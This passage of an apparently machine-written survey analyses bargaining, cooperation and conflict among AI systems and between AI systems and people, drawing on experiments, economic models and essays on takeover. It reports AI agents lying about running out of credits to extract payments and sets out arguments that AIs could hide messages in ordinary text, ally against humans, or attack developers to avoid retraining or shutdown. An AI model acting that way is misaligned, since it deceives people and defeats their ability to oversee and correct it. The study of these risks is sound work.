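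A platform's owner could write the rules instead, but it may have its own agents in the market. The organisations that use the platform could agree on rules and each check them, as in the shared record, but they would have to bargain over what to forbid, and each would prefer rules that suited its own agents. Governments can punish the companies behind the agents, which matters because the operator, not its agents, did the cheating in the last town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues see their record as a way to give courts and regulators evidence, not to replace them. None of these studies shows how the parties would settle on rules, because the researchers chose the institutions and, in most cases, the offences.

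### Harms that fixed rules miss

Software can reliably block an action only if it can recognise the action from its form, as it can with a command to transfer money. It cannot reliably tell what a message will mean to the agent that reads it. In the town run by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents could still use permitted messages to insult or mislead each other, or to plan together against a third agent.

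Counting forbidden actions can miss a lot of misconduct, as the Claude town in Emergence World shows. Its agents committed no violence, theft or arson, but they had more confirmed deceptions than those of any other town. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, when the town's accounts showed it still had some. The rules prohibited deception, but the agents lied in ordinary conversation, which the software did not block.

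Akkil and colleagues found these lies by having a language model flag suspicious statements and then checking them against the town's records. The model flagged 28 statements in the mixed town. According to the records, 12 were deceptive and 7 were not, and the other 9 could not be checked. Some of the mistakenly flagged statements were truthful reports of a theft or a fire, so an institution that punished agents based on the flags alone would have punished some of the victims.

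Other damaging claims cannot be checked. In Ng and Shen's market, the most effective saboteurs mentioned a real trade and then added an accusation about motives, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for another agent. Honest agents could look up the trade but not the motive. In the 50 rounds after the saboteurs arrived, honest agents made 28% fewer trades with each other than when the cheats were simple programs. The mediator could guarantee a trade once two agents had agreed to it, but it could not get them to keep trading with each other.

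## What bargains among AI systems could do to the long-run future

The agents in the experiments bargained over bicycles, drinks and clinic appointments, and a party that did badly could try again. Much more capable systems might bargain over whole industries, or over resources in space that nobody owns yet, and their agreements could outlast everyone alive today. The systems could divide the resources and keep to the division, merge their separate goals into one, fight a destructive war, or go on competing while nobody, human or machine, decides where the competition leads. None of this has happened, so the literature consists of models, invented scenarios and informed guesses.

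### Dividing the resources

Suppose A and B have 50 units of energy and 50 units of matter to divide. A values each unit of energy at 1.5 and each unit of matter at 0.5, perhaps because it wants to run calculations. B values them the other way around, perhaps because it wants to build things. If they share both resources equally, each gets a total value of 25 × 1.5 + 25 × 0.5 = 50. If A then swaps all its matter for all of B's energy, each gets 50 × 1.5 = 75.

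Two equally strong sides can both do better by trading than by fighting, even if the fight would destroy nothing. If winning everything is worth 100 to each side, each can expect only 50 from a fight. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay on cooperation between value systems, applies this reasoning to deep ecologists, who want to leave nature alone, and people who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If those who want to reduce suffering choose the methods that the ecologists mind least, each side gets a value of 60 for certain instead of an expected 50 from a winner-takes-all contest. Two sides that want exactly opposite things have nothing to gain from trading.

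To reach such a division, the parties have to overcome the secrets, distrust and incompatible demands that can stop capable bargainers from agreeing. For the division to last, each party must also stay strong enough that the others would not gain by attacking its share. In a scenario from Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. One is expanding faster than the others, but to avoid conflict they divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. Each then fortifies its sector in case of a later war.

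New technology could upset this balance. A 2020 summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a second technological leap that gives one of several superintelligent systems a decisive advantage over the others. A party that foresaw such a leap by its rival might attack first, as B did in the example where A was about to become stronger.

### How an early lead could become permanent

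A party can also gain a lasting advantage without breaking any agreement. Suppose A and B both collect resources that nobody owns, and each doubles its holdings every year, but A starts one year earlier. A then stays twice as large as B and has two-thirds of the total when the resources run out. If holdings double every month instead, a one-year lead makes A 4,096 times as large, and B ends up with less than 0.03%. Even if B had caught up with A's technology by then, it would have nothing left to collect.

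*How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, applies this concern to the solar system, which offers perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim enough of this energy to outgrow all its rivals without military action. Since almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, the essay suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement and restricting early claims.

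A lead affects negotiations even before any resources have been claimed. A system that could take two-thirds of the resources without an agreement would not accept a smaller share under one. If AGI enforced the agreement, its terms could outlast the advantage that produced them, whereas treaties between states often lapse because governments change or the weaker side grows stronger. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions among the developments that could fix the course of the future, along with a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. The essay calls such events fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive, but does not express confidence that they will occur. Lasting enforcement would protect a fair treaty as well as an unfair one, so the terms at signing would matter far more than usual.

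### Merging goals

AI systems could agree to a value merger, which replaces their separate goals with one joint goal, rather than divide resources among themselves. In a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AI systems to companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when they keep secrets from each other. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but then have to keep their managers and staff working for the owners' benefit.

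AI systems might avoid this last problem too. Two of them could build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and property to it. They would have to check the new system only while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AI systems might merge into one, simply to gain as much as possible from cooperation.

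The weighted average comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Let *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> measure how well an outcome satisfies each party's goal. The merged system then maximises

*w*<sub>A</sub>*U*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*U*<sub>B</sub>,

where the weights *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> add up to 1. With equal weights, a unit of energy adds 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to this sum if the system uses it for A's goal, and 0.25 if it uses it for B's. The system therefore devotes all the energy to A's goal and all the matter to B's. Each goal scores 75, the same as with trade, and nobody has to enforce a contract afterwards.

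Choosing the weights is difficult because they do not produce shares in the same proportion. *Values handshakes*, a page on the forum LessWrong, suggests that superintelligent systems could merge in proportion to their strength or their chances of winning a war. In the dispute over the cluster, A had a 60% chance of winning, so the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4. Because both parties valued every unit of computing time equally, the merged system would do best by spending every unit on A's goal. A would get all 100 units and B would get none, so B would rather fight, which is worth 30 units to it.

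With energy and matter, any weight for A between 0.25 and 0.75 produces the same 75–75 outcome, while a weight above 0.75 gives A's goal everything. The parties therefore have to agree on an outcome as well as on weights. They could guarantee each goal a minimum, or have the merged system draw lots. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two nations building one powerful AI together and notes that a machine serving only the first nation would also lie on the Pareto frontier, though the second would hardly agree to it.

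A merger also requires goals that the parties can write down or copy. Critch says that specifying a goal to a machine is notoriously difficult, and nobody has shown how to extract a goal from a large neural network and combine it with another. Each party would have reason to exaggerate how well it could do alone.

A completed merger should last as long as the new system keeps its goal and no party has held anything back. A hidden copy of A with a secret reserve could reopen the bargain later. Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal. A trusted third party could check that they had all done so, but once only two groups remained, there would be no third party.

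Human control might be another obstacle. The later post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that people cannot correct, or can correct only in a different way. If merging gives a large advantage, corrigible AIs might fall behind.

### Weights that follow predictions

If A and B disagree about facts as well as goals, fixed weights miss possible gains. Dai had suggested that the merged system could also average the parties' beliefs. Critch proved that an efficient system must evaluate each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and must shift the weights towards whichever party better predicts what the system observes.

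The calculation resembles the way a rational person updates a belief. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and then something happens to which A had given a probability of 0.9 and B only 0.3:

- A: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- B: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

Dividing each result by their sum, 0.60, gives A a new weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25.

B accepts this rule in advance because it expects to win most such bets. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27. With equal fixed weights, the robot would always cut the cake in half, and each would get 20. Critch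 showed that every choice of fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

But Alice and Bob cannot both be right. If red and green are equally likely, the bet gives each 15 on average, which is less than they would get by sharing. So an agreement can be efficient according to the parties' own beliefs and still leave both with less than they could have had.

The shifts also accumulate. If A's second prediction beats B's by the same margin, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. A system that then had to divide the energy and matter would use all of it for A's goal. Over a long future, a small but steady advantage in predicting facts could decide whose values count. B could insist on a guaranteed minimum, but would have to give up some of the bets it expects to win.

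Critch's result assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. A party that knew its partner had seen useful evidence might change its mind, or offer some of its weight in exchange for the evidence. If the parties come to share the same beliefs, the weights stop changing and Harsanyi's formula is enough.

### Why efficiency does not protect outsiders

Whether an agreement is efficient, meaning on the Pareto frontier, depends only on how it affects the parties to it. Suppose a third party, C, lives on 20 of the 50 units of matter. If A and B ignore C, they can trade as before and get 75 each. If they leave C's matter alone, B gets only 30 × 1.5 = 45. Taking everything from C is efficient for A and B, and nothing in their negotiation gives either a reason to leave C's matter alone. In a merger, C's goal likewise has no weight unless A or B cares about C.

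C can be harmed even if nobody intends it. In Critch's scenario, the automated organisations gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive but machines do not.

The economist Robin Hanson hoped that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines by owning property. If the machines used laws to keep the peace among themselves, the same laws could protect people's savings. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues in response that merged systems would not need laws to keep the peace. Easier cooperation among AI systems could therefore remove the legal protection people were relying on. Whether people could join the bargain themselves depends on what they could offer.

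### A destructive war

A war between AI systems could have the same causes as any other failed bargain, but its long-run effects depend on what is left afterwards. If both sides survive with half their resources, they can bargain again over what remains. The damage becomes permanent if the war destroys what the survivors need to rebuild, or if the winner becomes too strong for anyone to challenge.

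Critch's post describes a war that people might have no time to stop. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises total retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, which triggers a war that kills everyone. The machines retaliate automatically in one version, while in another people decide, but they have public orders to retaliate and act on the same false report. Better detectors would make this less likely, but Critch also blames the policy of answering threats with threats. A slower war would give someone more chance to make peace, though it could still end in extinction.

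*Values handshakes* is more optimistic. It argues that two superintelligent systems could both predict who would win a war, which would make fighting pointless. But they would have to make the same prediction, and they might not if either kept its strength secret. The page also argues that the loser might have some terrible last resort, the most extreme example being a physical process that destroys the universe. Such a threat prevents war only if the stronger side believes it, and preparing to carry it out creates a new risk of accidents.

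### One dominant power or several

A merger or a victory could leave the world with a singleton, which Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone helps to enforce. It does not have to control daily life, and its inhabitants could pursue very different goals.

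Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It could prevent arms races and a rush into space that uses up the resources there. It could also stop one group from using a technological lead to take nearly everything, and it could steer evolution away from outcomes that nobody would want.

A bad singleton is dangerous because it has no rivals to limit the harm. When a single country is badly run, other countries can overtake it, some of its people can leave, and ideas from elsewhere can reach those who stay. None of this would be possible if one agency controlled the whole civilisation. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind control might let a singleton prevent internal challenges forever.

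He thought that civilisation would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations. Participants in *Pause at Least After Unipolarity*, a LessWrong discussion, disagree about this. One cites AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that a single power may seem natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted a global war, a world government or a collapse in population by 2000, but none of these happened. Another participant still thinks history suggests that a single power will emerge in the long run.

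*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, says that one AI system is likely to become the sole power if the first to seek power can gain it quickly compared with the time before the second appears. It describes this idea as still too vague to yield a probability. It also suggests that a world with several such systems is likely to be safer for humanity than one with a single system.

### Competition that nobody steers

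Critch's post describes how a world with several powers could still end in disaster. In its main scenario, companies adopt software that takes over more and more of their managers' work. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and trade increasingly with one another, while companies that keep people in charge fall behind. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to convince a court that anyone has been harmed. In one version, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. By the time people understand that the companies' goals do not include human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them.

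Critch tells several versions of the story, with different people and machines taking the same steps. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going. Shutting down one AI system or company would likewise leave the competition in place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure and give organisations better ways to cooperate, as well as build agents that care about human survival.

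For this course to last, organisations that neglect human needs must keep outgrowing those that do not. The advantage of neglecting them may be small. Suppose one organisation reinvests 95% of its income and spends the rest on people, while its rivals reinvest 99%. If growth rates are proportional to reinvestment, it will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time its rivals have grown 10,000-fold. It would fall behind slowly, and governments could make up the difference with taxes. A rule that made each decision wait several hours for a person would handicap it far more against rivals that decide in seconds.

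*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without an AI system ever seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces both, that reason weakens. Voting and other formal channels of influence could also become less effective, and a loss of influence in one area could speed up losses in the others.

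The process might begin while people are still working. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent agents. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still appear to be doing it.

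*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, replies that people would still own capital after their labour had lost its value. Loyal AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. This would probably concentrate wealth among a few people but would not disempower everyone. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. The notes guess that, if the technical problem of alignment is solved, all humans losing power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They also argue that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be good for people, because the AI might make better decisions.

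*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, adds that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence, so a period of heavy reliance on AI would not be enough.

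Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. People react to what they expect a technology to do, much as customers who fear a bank's failure can cause it by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore provoke organised resistance long before people lost their influence. This possibility makes a smooth, unopposed decline in human influence less likely, though Jedlička does not claim that resistance would end well, since a major social conflict could itself be dangerous.

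Defenders of the gradual account answer that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to act together. If several governments in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race. But they might instead start a commitment race, or each might advise its government against sharing power because that government would probably lose its share later.

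## Whether AI systems would bargain with people or against them

People might take part in the bargains that highly capable AI systems make, or they might end up like C, whose land A and B could use up without breaking any agreement. Some hope that people could play the systems against each other, since systems with different goals are rivals. People could set one system to watch another, or side with whichever offered better terms. Others expect the systems to postpone their conflicts until they have taken what people own.

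### The case for an alliance against people

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay on LessWrong, imagines several AGIs of similar ability, none of which cares about people. It compares humanity to a tribe visited by two rival colonial powers. A clever tribesman secretly offers each power his help against the other. But the powers' envoys meet each other far more often than they meet him, and they can convey with a glance what takes him ten minutes to explain. Both powers soon learn of his scheme and use it in their own negotiations. They make each other better offers than he could and finally conspire against him, although they hate each other more than they dislike the tribe.

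AI systems could likewise exchange many proposals while people were still considering one. They could hide messages in ordinary text through slight changes of wording that only another such system would notice. The essay suggests that they might coordinate without messages, because good reasoners tend to reason alike and each could work out what the others would do. Two close friends questioned separately can guess each other's alibi in the same way. A third suspect who knows them less well tells a different story and looks like the liar, even though neither friend meant to harm him.

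AI systems may also be better at checking each other's honesty. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that they could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a third AI that represents them all. People could not take part on equal terms, because they could not design a trustworthy mind or recognise a design that would cheat them. An AI could teach them how, but the LessWrong essay argues that it would have no reason to, since every extra party to the agreement leaves less for the others.

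Some people hope that AI systems would respect human property in order to protect property rights among themselves. The book's supplement argues that AI systems could keep their promises to each other while breaking those they made to people, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without anyone concluding that he robs his neighbours. It compares a world where people still owned most things to a city whose laws put mice in charge, and says that nobody could predict how the arrangement would end, but that it would be surprising if it lasted. It also considers it quite possible that one AI will dominate from the start, which would leave people with no rival AI to use against it.

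### How well the premises hold up

Speed matters most when a negotiation takes many rounds of offers. An AI can expose a plot with a single message, which it can send to a person as easily as to another AI. Faster negotiation would help AI systems find good terms with each other, but they might still prefer an offer from people.

The claim that good reasoners will think alike is weaker. As Torges argued, equally rational systems can follow different standards of fairness, so they could agree about the facts and still disagree about how to divide the gains. Most of the evidence of coordination from 2026 also involves similar agents, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. In Vending-Bench Arena, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol quickly broke its price agreement with other companies' models.

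Mutual inspection depends on technology that nobody has yet, though much more capable systems might develop it. But the LessWrong essay accepts that these systems would have to take control from people before they could build their joint successor, and that each might then try to sabotage the successor in its own favour. It argues that people sometimes conclude treaties despite such risks, and that superintelligent systems should do at least as well.

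Until the successor existed, the rebels would have no trusted enforcer. They could not enforce their agreements in courts they were planning to overthrow, and each would know that its allies were willing to lie and break the law. Revolutionary movements have often turned on their own members for similar reasons. To be safe, each system would need enough power after the takeover to deter the others.

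Suppose that two AI systems, A and B, have a 0.6 chance of seizing 100 units from people and have agreed to share them equally. If the plot fails, they get nothing. If A trusts B completely, the plot is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 units to A. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will take everything afterwards, the plot is worth only 15. People could then persuade A to expose B by offering it 20 units. But if A thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will keep their word, their offer is worth 10, and A stays with B.

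People have some advantages in such a contest. They have courts and a legal system they want to preserve, and a single company or a few wealthy individuals could pay a modest reward. An AI that has little use for more resources might prefer a small, safe payment to a large gamble, but one that wants as much as possible might demand a large part of everything humanity will ever own, which few people could credibly promise. And if AI systems became much more capable than people, people might not be able to tell which of two systems accusing each other was honest.

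A larger alliance is harder to keep secret. If each of 20 systems independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that none does is 36%. Copies of one model would not decide independently, so this protection requires real differences between the systems.

In a comment on the LessWrong essay, one reader predicts two rival coalitions instead of a single alliance. AI systems that partly share human goals would unite around humanity's interests, as the Allies united around democracy in the Second World War, and the rest would join forces in response. People would then have powerful AI systems on their side without having to offer them more than rivals could. But this requires some systems to care about people at least a little, which the essay's scenario rules out.

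### Property and contracts for AI systems

People cannot make an AI system a credible offer if the law treats it as an object. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict. An AI belongs to its developer, who may delete or retrain it at will. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, for example, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. A capable AI can foresee this and has reason to act against the developer first.

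Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. An attack by people includes switching the AI off or retraining it. The AI's payoff comes first:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects to lose everything.

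A law against deleting AI systems could give both sides a reason to avoid conflict, but the arrangement would be fragile. Suppose people could still make the AI work for them, but had to treat it well enough that obeying was worth 1,500 to it and 3,500 to them. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting, and people would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. But suppose a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would need at least 1,000 to obey, and people would do better to leave it alone than to give up more than 999. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the law would last, since people would gain by repealing it.

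Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from any attack.

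Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involves a party that could soon do without the other.

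In the model, peace also depends on both sides expecting many future trades. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required. But with too much discounting, no number of trades is enough. If each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, a side can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, and a surprise attack is still the better choice. Larger trades would restore the incentive for peace.

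Even then, mutual attack remains a Nash equilibrium. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by continuing to trade. Contracts can make peace worthwhile for two sides that trust each other, but they do not remove the danger that each attacks for fear that the other will.

Critics of legal rights for AI systems also worry that a patient AI would trade honestly until it was rich enough to rebel. *How to Count AIs*, which proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could own assets, answers that such an AI would gather resources even without legal rights. If it could own assets legally, it would hold them where authorities could see and confiscate them. This safeguard works only while the authorities remain strong enough to confiscate the assets.

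### How a war could start and spread

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines the danger of mutual fear more closely by applying Fearon's theory to AI systems with roughly human abilities. These systems would not need their own government to fight a war, since most human wars today are civil wars.

Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. They would have no earlier war of this kind to judge from, and an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory. People may also be overconfident because they assume that AI systems will always obey. Each side could bluff more easily than a state can, because its opponent would have little evidence to check the bluff against.

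People might want to fight while they could still win, as in the earlier example where B attacked before A could grow stronger. AI systems could gain strength steadily as developers used more data and computing power, or suddenly by developing unexpected abilities or improving themselves. Goldstein points out that the obvious compromises would also shift power. Allowing an AI to improve itself a little would strengthen it in the next negotiation, and accepting an off switch would weaken it.

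Once a war has begun, both sides may want to limit it. In Goldstein's model, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

States often coordinate on limits using focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for human ones being spared. The AI systems' data centres may stand inside human cities, and biological weapons would not hurt them.

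Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting their growth, and perhaps giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. He also revives a 1955 idea of Leo Szilard's, a published "price list" that would match each human city with a computing cluster of equal value. Some of his proposals conflict. He recommends building AI systems with varied designs to make it harder for them to act together, but a state of their own would give them institutions for coordinating.

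Goldstein's analysis does not cover AI systems dramatically stronger than people. Such systems would lose almost nothing by fighting, and he compares bargaining between them and people to bargaining between a person and an anthill.

### Trade with a superintelligence

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, November 2025) presents an economic model of this harder case. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants the zinc they own to make paperclips, then removes people's protections one at a time.

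At first, people can punish theft. Suppose they would lose 50 units if the AI stole the zinc and they did nothing, but only 30 if they recovered it and punished the AI. They would rather punish the AI, so their threat is credible. If the penalty leaves the AI worse off than paying for the zinc, it will trade. If people would instead lose 70 units by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they would put up with the theft, and the AI, knowing this, would steal.

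Thompson next makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. Suppose the local AI can take everything, worth 100 units this year, but will get only 20 a year afterwards because people leave. It could instead skim off 60 units every year and leave people just enough to make them stay. If the AI values next year's income at a fraction δ (delta) of this year's, skimming is at least as good when

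δ(100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60,

which means when δ is at least 0.5. An AI that cares about next year at least half as much as this year will therefore leave people something. It will not pay for the zinc, because skimming is cheaper.

In the third version, people have nowhere to go, either because one AI dominates or because several AI systems collude. Stealing everything still lowers the AI's later income, because people who expect to lose what they make have little reason to produce more. With the same figures, a sufficiently patient AI taxes people at 60 units a year instead of taking everything. Thompson calls such an AI a rational autocrat. By the same logic, it could also enslave people, giving them food and medical care whenever these raise output.

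In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 units to the AI on delivery, and the AI could gain 40 immediately by getting resources elsewhere. It will pay if it values a later unit at least 80% as much as an immediate one, and otherwise it will leave people alone. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

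Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once:

- People cannot impose credible sanctions.
- They cannot escape to a rival AI.
- The AI is too impatient to care about what they will produce later.

He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

People could avoid the worst outcome, however, and still live under heavy taxes or in slavery. An alliance between AI systems would also directly create the second condition, because people could no longer move to a rival.

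More importantly, the model assumes that the AI's income will fall if people stop working. Suppose machines could run the mines without people and yield 70 units a year. Stealing would then bring 100 units in the first year and 70 in every later year, which is better than a tax of 60 however patient the AI is. Patience might even harm people, because a patient AI has more reason to spend years building machines to replace them. Thompson replies that an AI might still leave mundane work to people so that it could spend its time on harder problems, such as interstellar travel.

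### Why an AI might not build a stronger one

AI systems might also hold back because they could not control what they built. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts with an imaginary world where the strong can take everything from the weak. In this world, an AI wants to make paperclips but at first has no power to seize resources. If it could increase its power easily enough, it would eventually take everything.

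Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by creating other AI systems with specialised goals. The paperclip AI could safely create one that looks for better ways to make paperclips, since this helper would have no power to take its resources. But an AI that specialised in gaining power would become stronger than its creator and could take the creator's resources too. The paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch on such an AI. It would have to get its materials through voluntary trade, so people would be no worse off.

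The creator might try to give its helper the goal of handing over whatever it seized. Gans replies that the helper could never be certain it had gathered enough power and might keep using resources to gain more. He accepts that the argument fails if an AI can strengthen itself while keeping its original goal, and leaves open whether this is possible.

The alliance argument also depends on whether AI systems can build a successor that reliably keeps the goals they give it. If they can, Gans's obstacle disappears and rival systems can settle their differences through a joint successor. Otherwise, an alliance loses its best means of enforcement. *How to Count AIs* predicts that AI systems will work on this problem, because they too would face disobedient helpers, and suggests that they might invent ways to guarantee goals and make irrevocable commitments. Such tools could make AI systems safer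 for their creators, but could also help the systems unite against people.

Even if Gans is right, an AI's caution would protect people only if others shared it. AI companies build stronger systems whatever the existing ones might prefer. An AI might also take the risk itself if it expected a rival to create a powerful helper first.

### What people can offer or withhold

People could remain useful even if AI systems surpassed them at every task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Her accountant needs an hour but charges only $300. The lawyer gains $200 by hiring the accountant, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she would have spent on her taxes. Because of this principle, called comparative advantage, AI systems could benefit from hiring people for work that the systems could do faster themselves.

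Unlike an AI system, the lawyer cannot copy herself, and the accountant's food does not compete with anything she needs. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that the economics writer Noah Smith allows an exception in his own defence of human jobs. If energy can be turned into more computing power, it might be profitable to starve people and use the energy that would have fed them to run more AI.

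Mohseni calculates how useful people would have to be. His model describes an AI that cares only about its own output. Let *x* be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI, θ (theta) the share of its full output that the AI could produce without them, and γ (gamma) the share that they could destroy if bargaining failed. An agreement can leave people better off than before AI only if

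*x* < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose people need 20% of resources and cannot damage the AI. If the AI could produce 70% of its output without them, it would give up as much as 30% to keep their help, so a deal that meets their needs is possible. If it could produce 90% without them, it would give up at most 10%. That is too little unless people could also threaten to destroy more than another 10% of its output.

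This condition does not include the AI's overall ability. Even a vastly more capable AI would have reason to pay for people's help if it would lose 30% of its output without them. But greater ability will probably reduce its dependence on people, and the damage they could do might become small compared with its total output. The share people need could also fall as AI makes each resource more productive.

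Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. An AI with enough bargaining power can hold people close to their disagreement point, which is what they would have without a deal. If the AI could take their land or energy, that point may be worse than life before AI. People could then accept a peaceful, efficient agreement and still be poorer than if AI had never existed.

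The alliance argument matters most while AI systems still need people. If the systems competed for human help, each would have to offer more, but Mohseni shows that competition could not raise the human share above 1 − θ. An alliance would let them offer much less, as a cartel of employers can hold down wages, but they would still have reason to keep people alive and working. Once people contributed nothing and could do no damage, the systems would not need an alliance to exclude them, because no system would gain by dealing with people.

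The replies based on trade fail once people have nothing to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would no longer protect people in that case, and they exclude AI systems so strong that they "may simply not need anything from humans". AI systems might still buy land or minerals from people, but only until people had sold them all. Gans's argument does not depend on human usefulness, but it holds only if AI systems remain unable to create loyal helpers.

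Mohseni accepts that an AI that did not need people might have no reason to harm them if it could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI with unlimited use for resources could outbid people for land, energy and materials without violence. Similarly, the number of horses on American farms collapsed after tractors replaced them, although nobody was hostile to horses.

Laws could protect people for longer, but someone would have to enforce them against the AI. If the only enforcer strong enough were another AI, people would depend on whether that AI cared about them. Mohseni therefore recommends securing commitments about future terms while people can still halt the development of more independent AI, because anything negotiated later would reflect the AI's greater power.

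He also warns that some people will have more of this bargaining power than others. If AI systems still needed computer chips and ten countries could make them equally well, the countries would undercut each other until none gained from the trade. A coalition of these countries could demand a high price, but everyone else would then depend on it to share the proceeds.

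## Whether people can control interacting AI systems

People could end a harmful conflict or bargain between AI systems by switching the systems off, provided the systems did not resist. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out, almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, even if it has no survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

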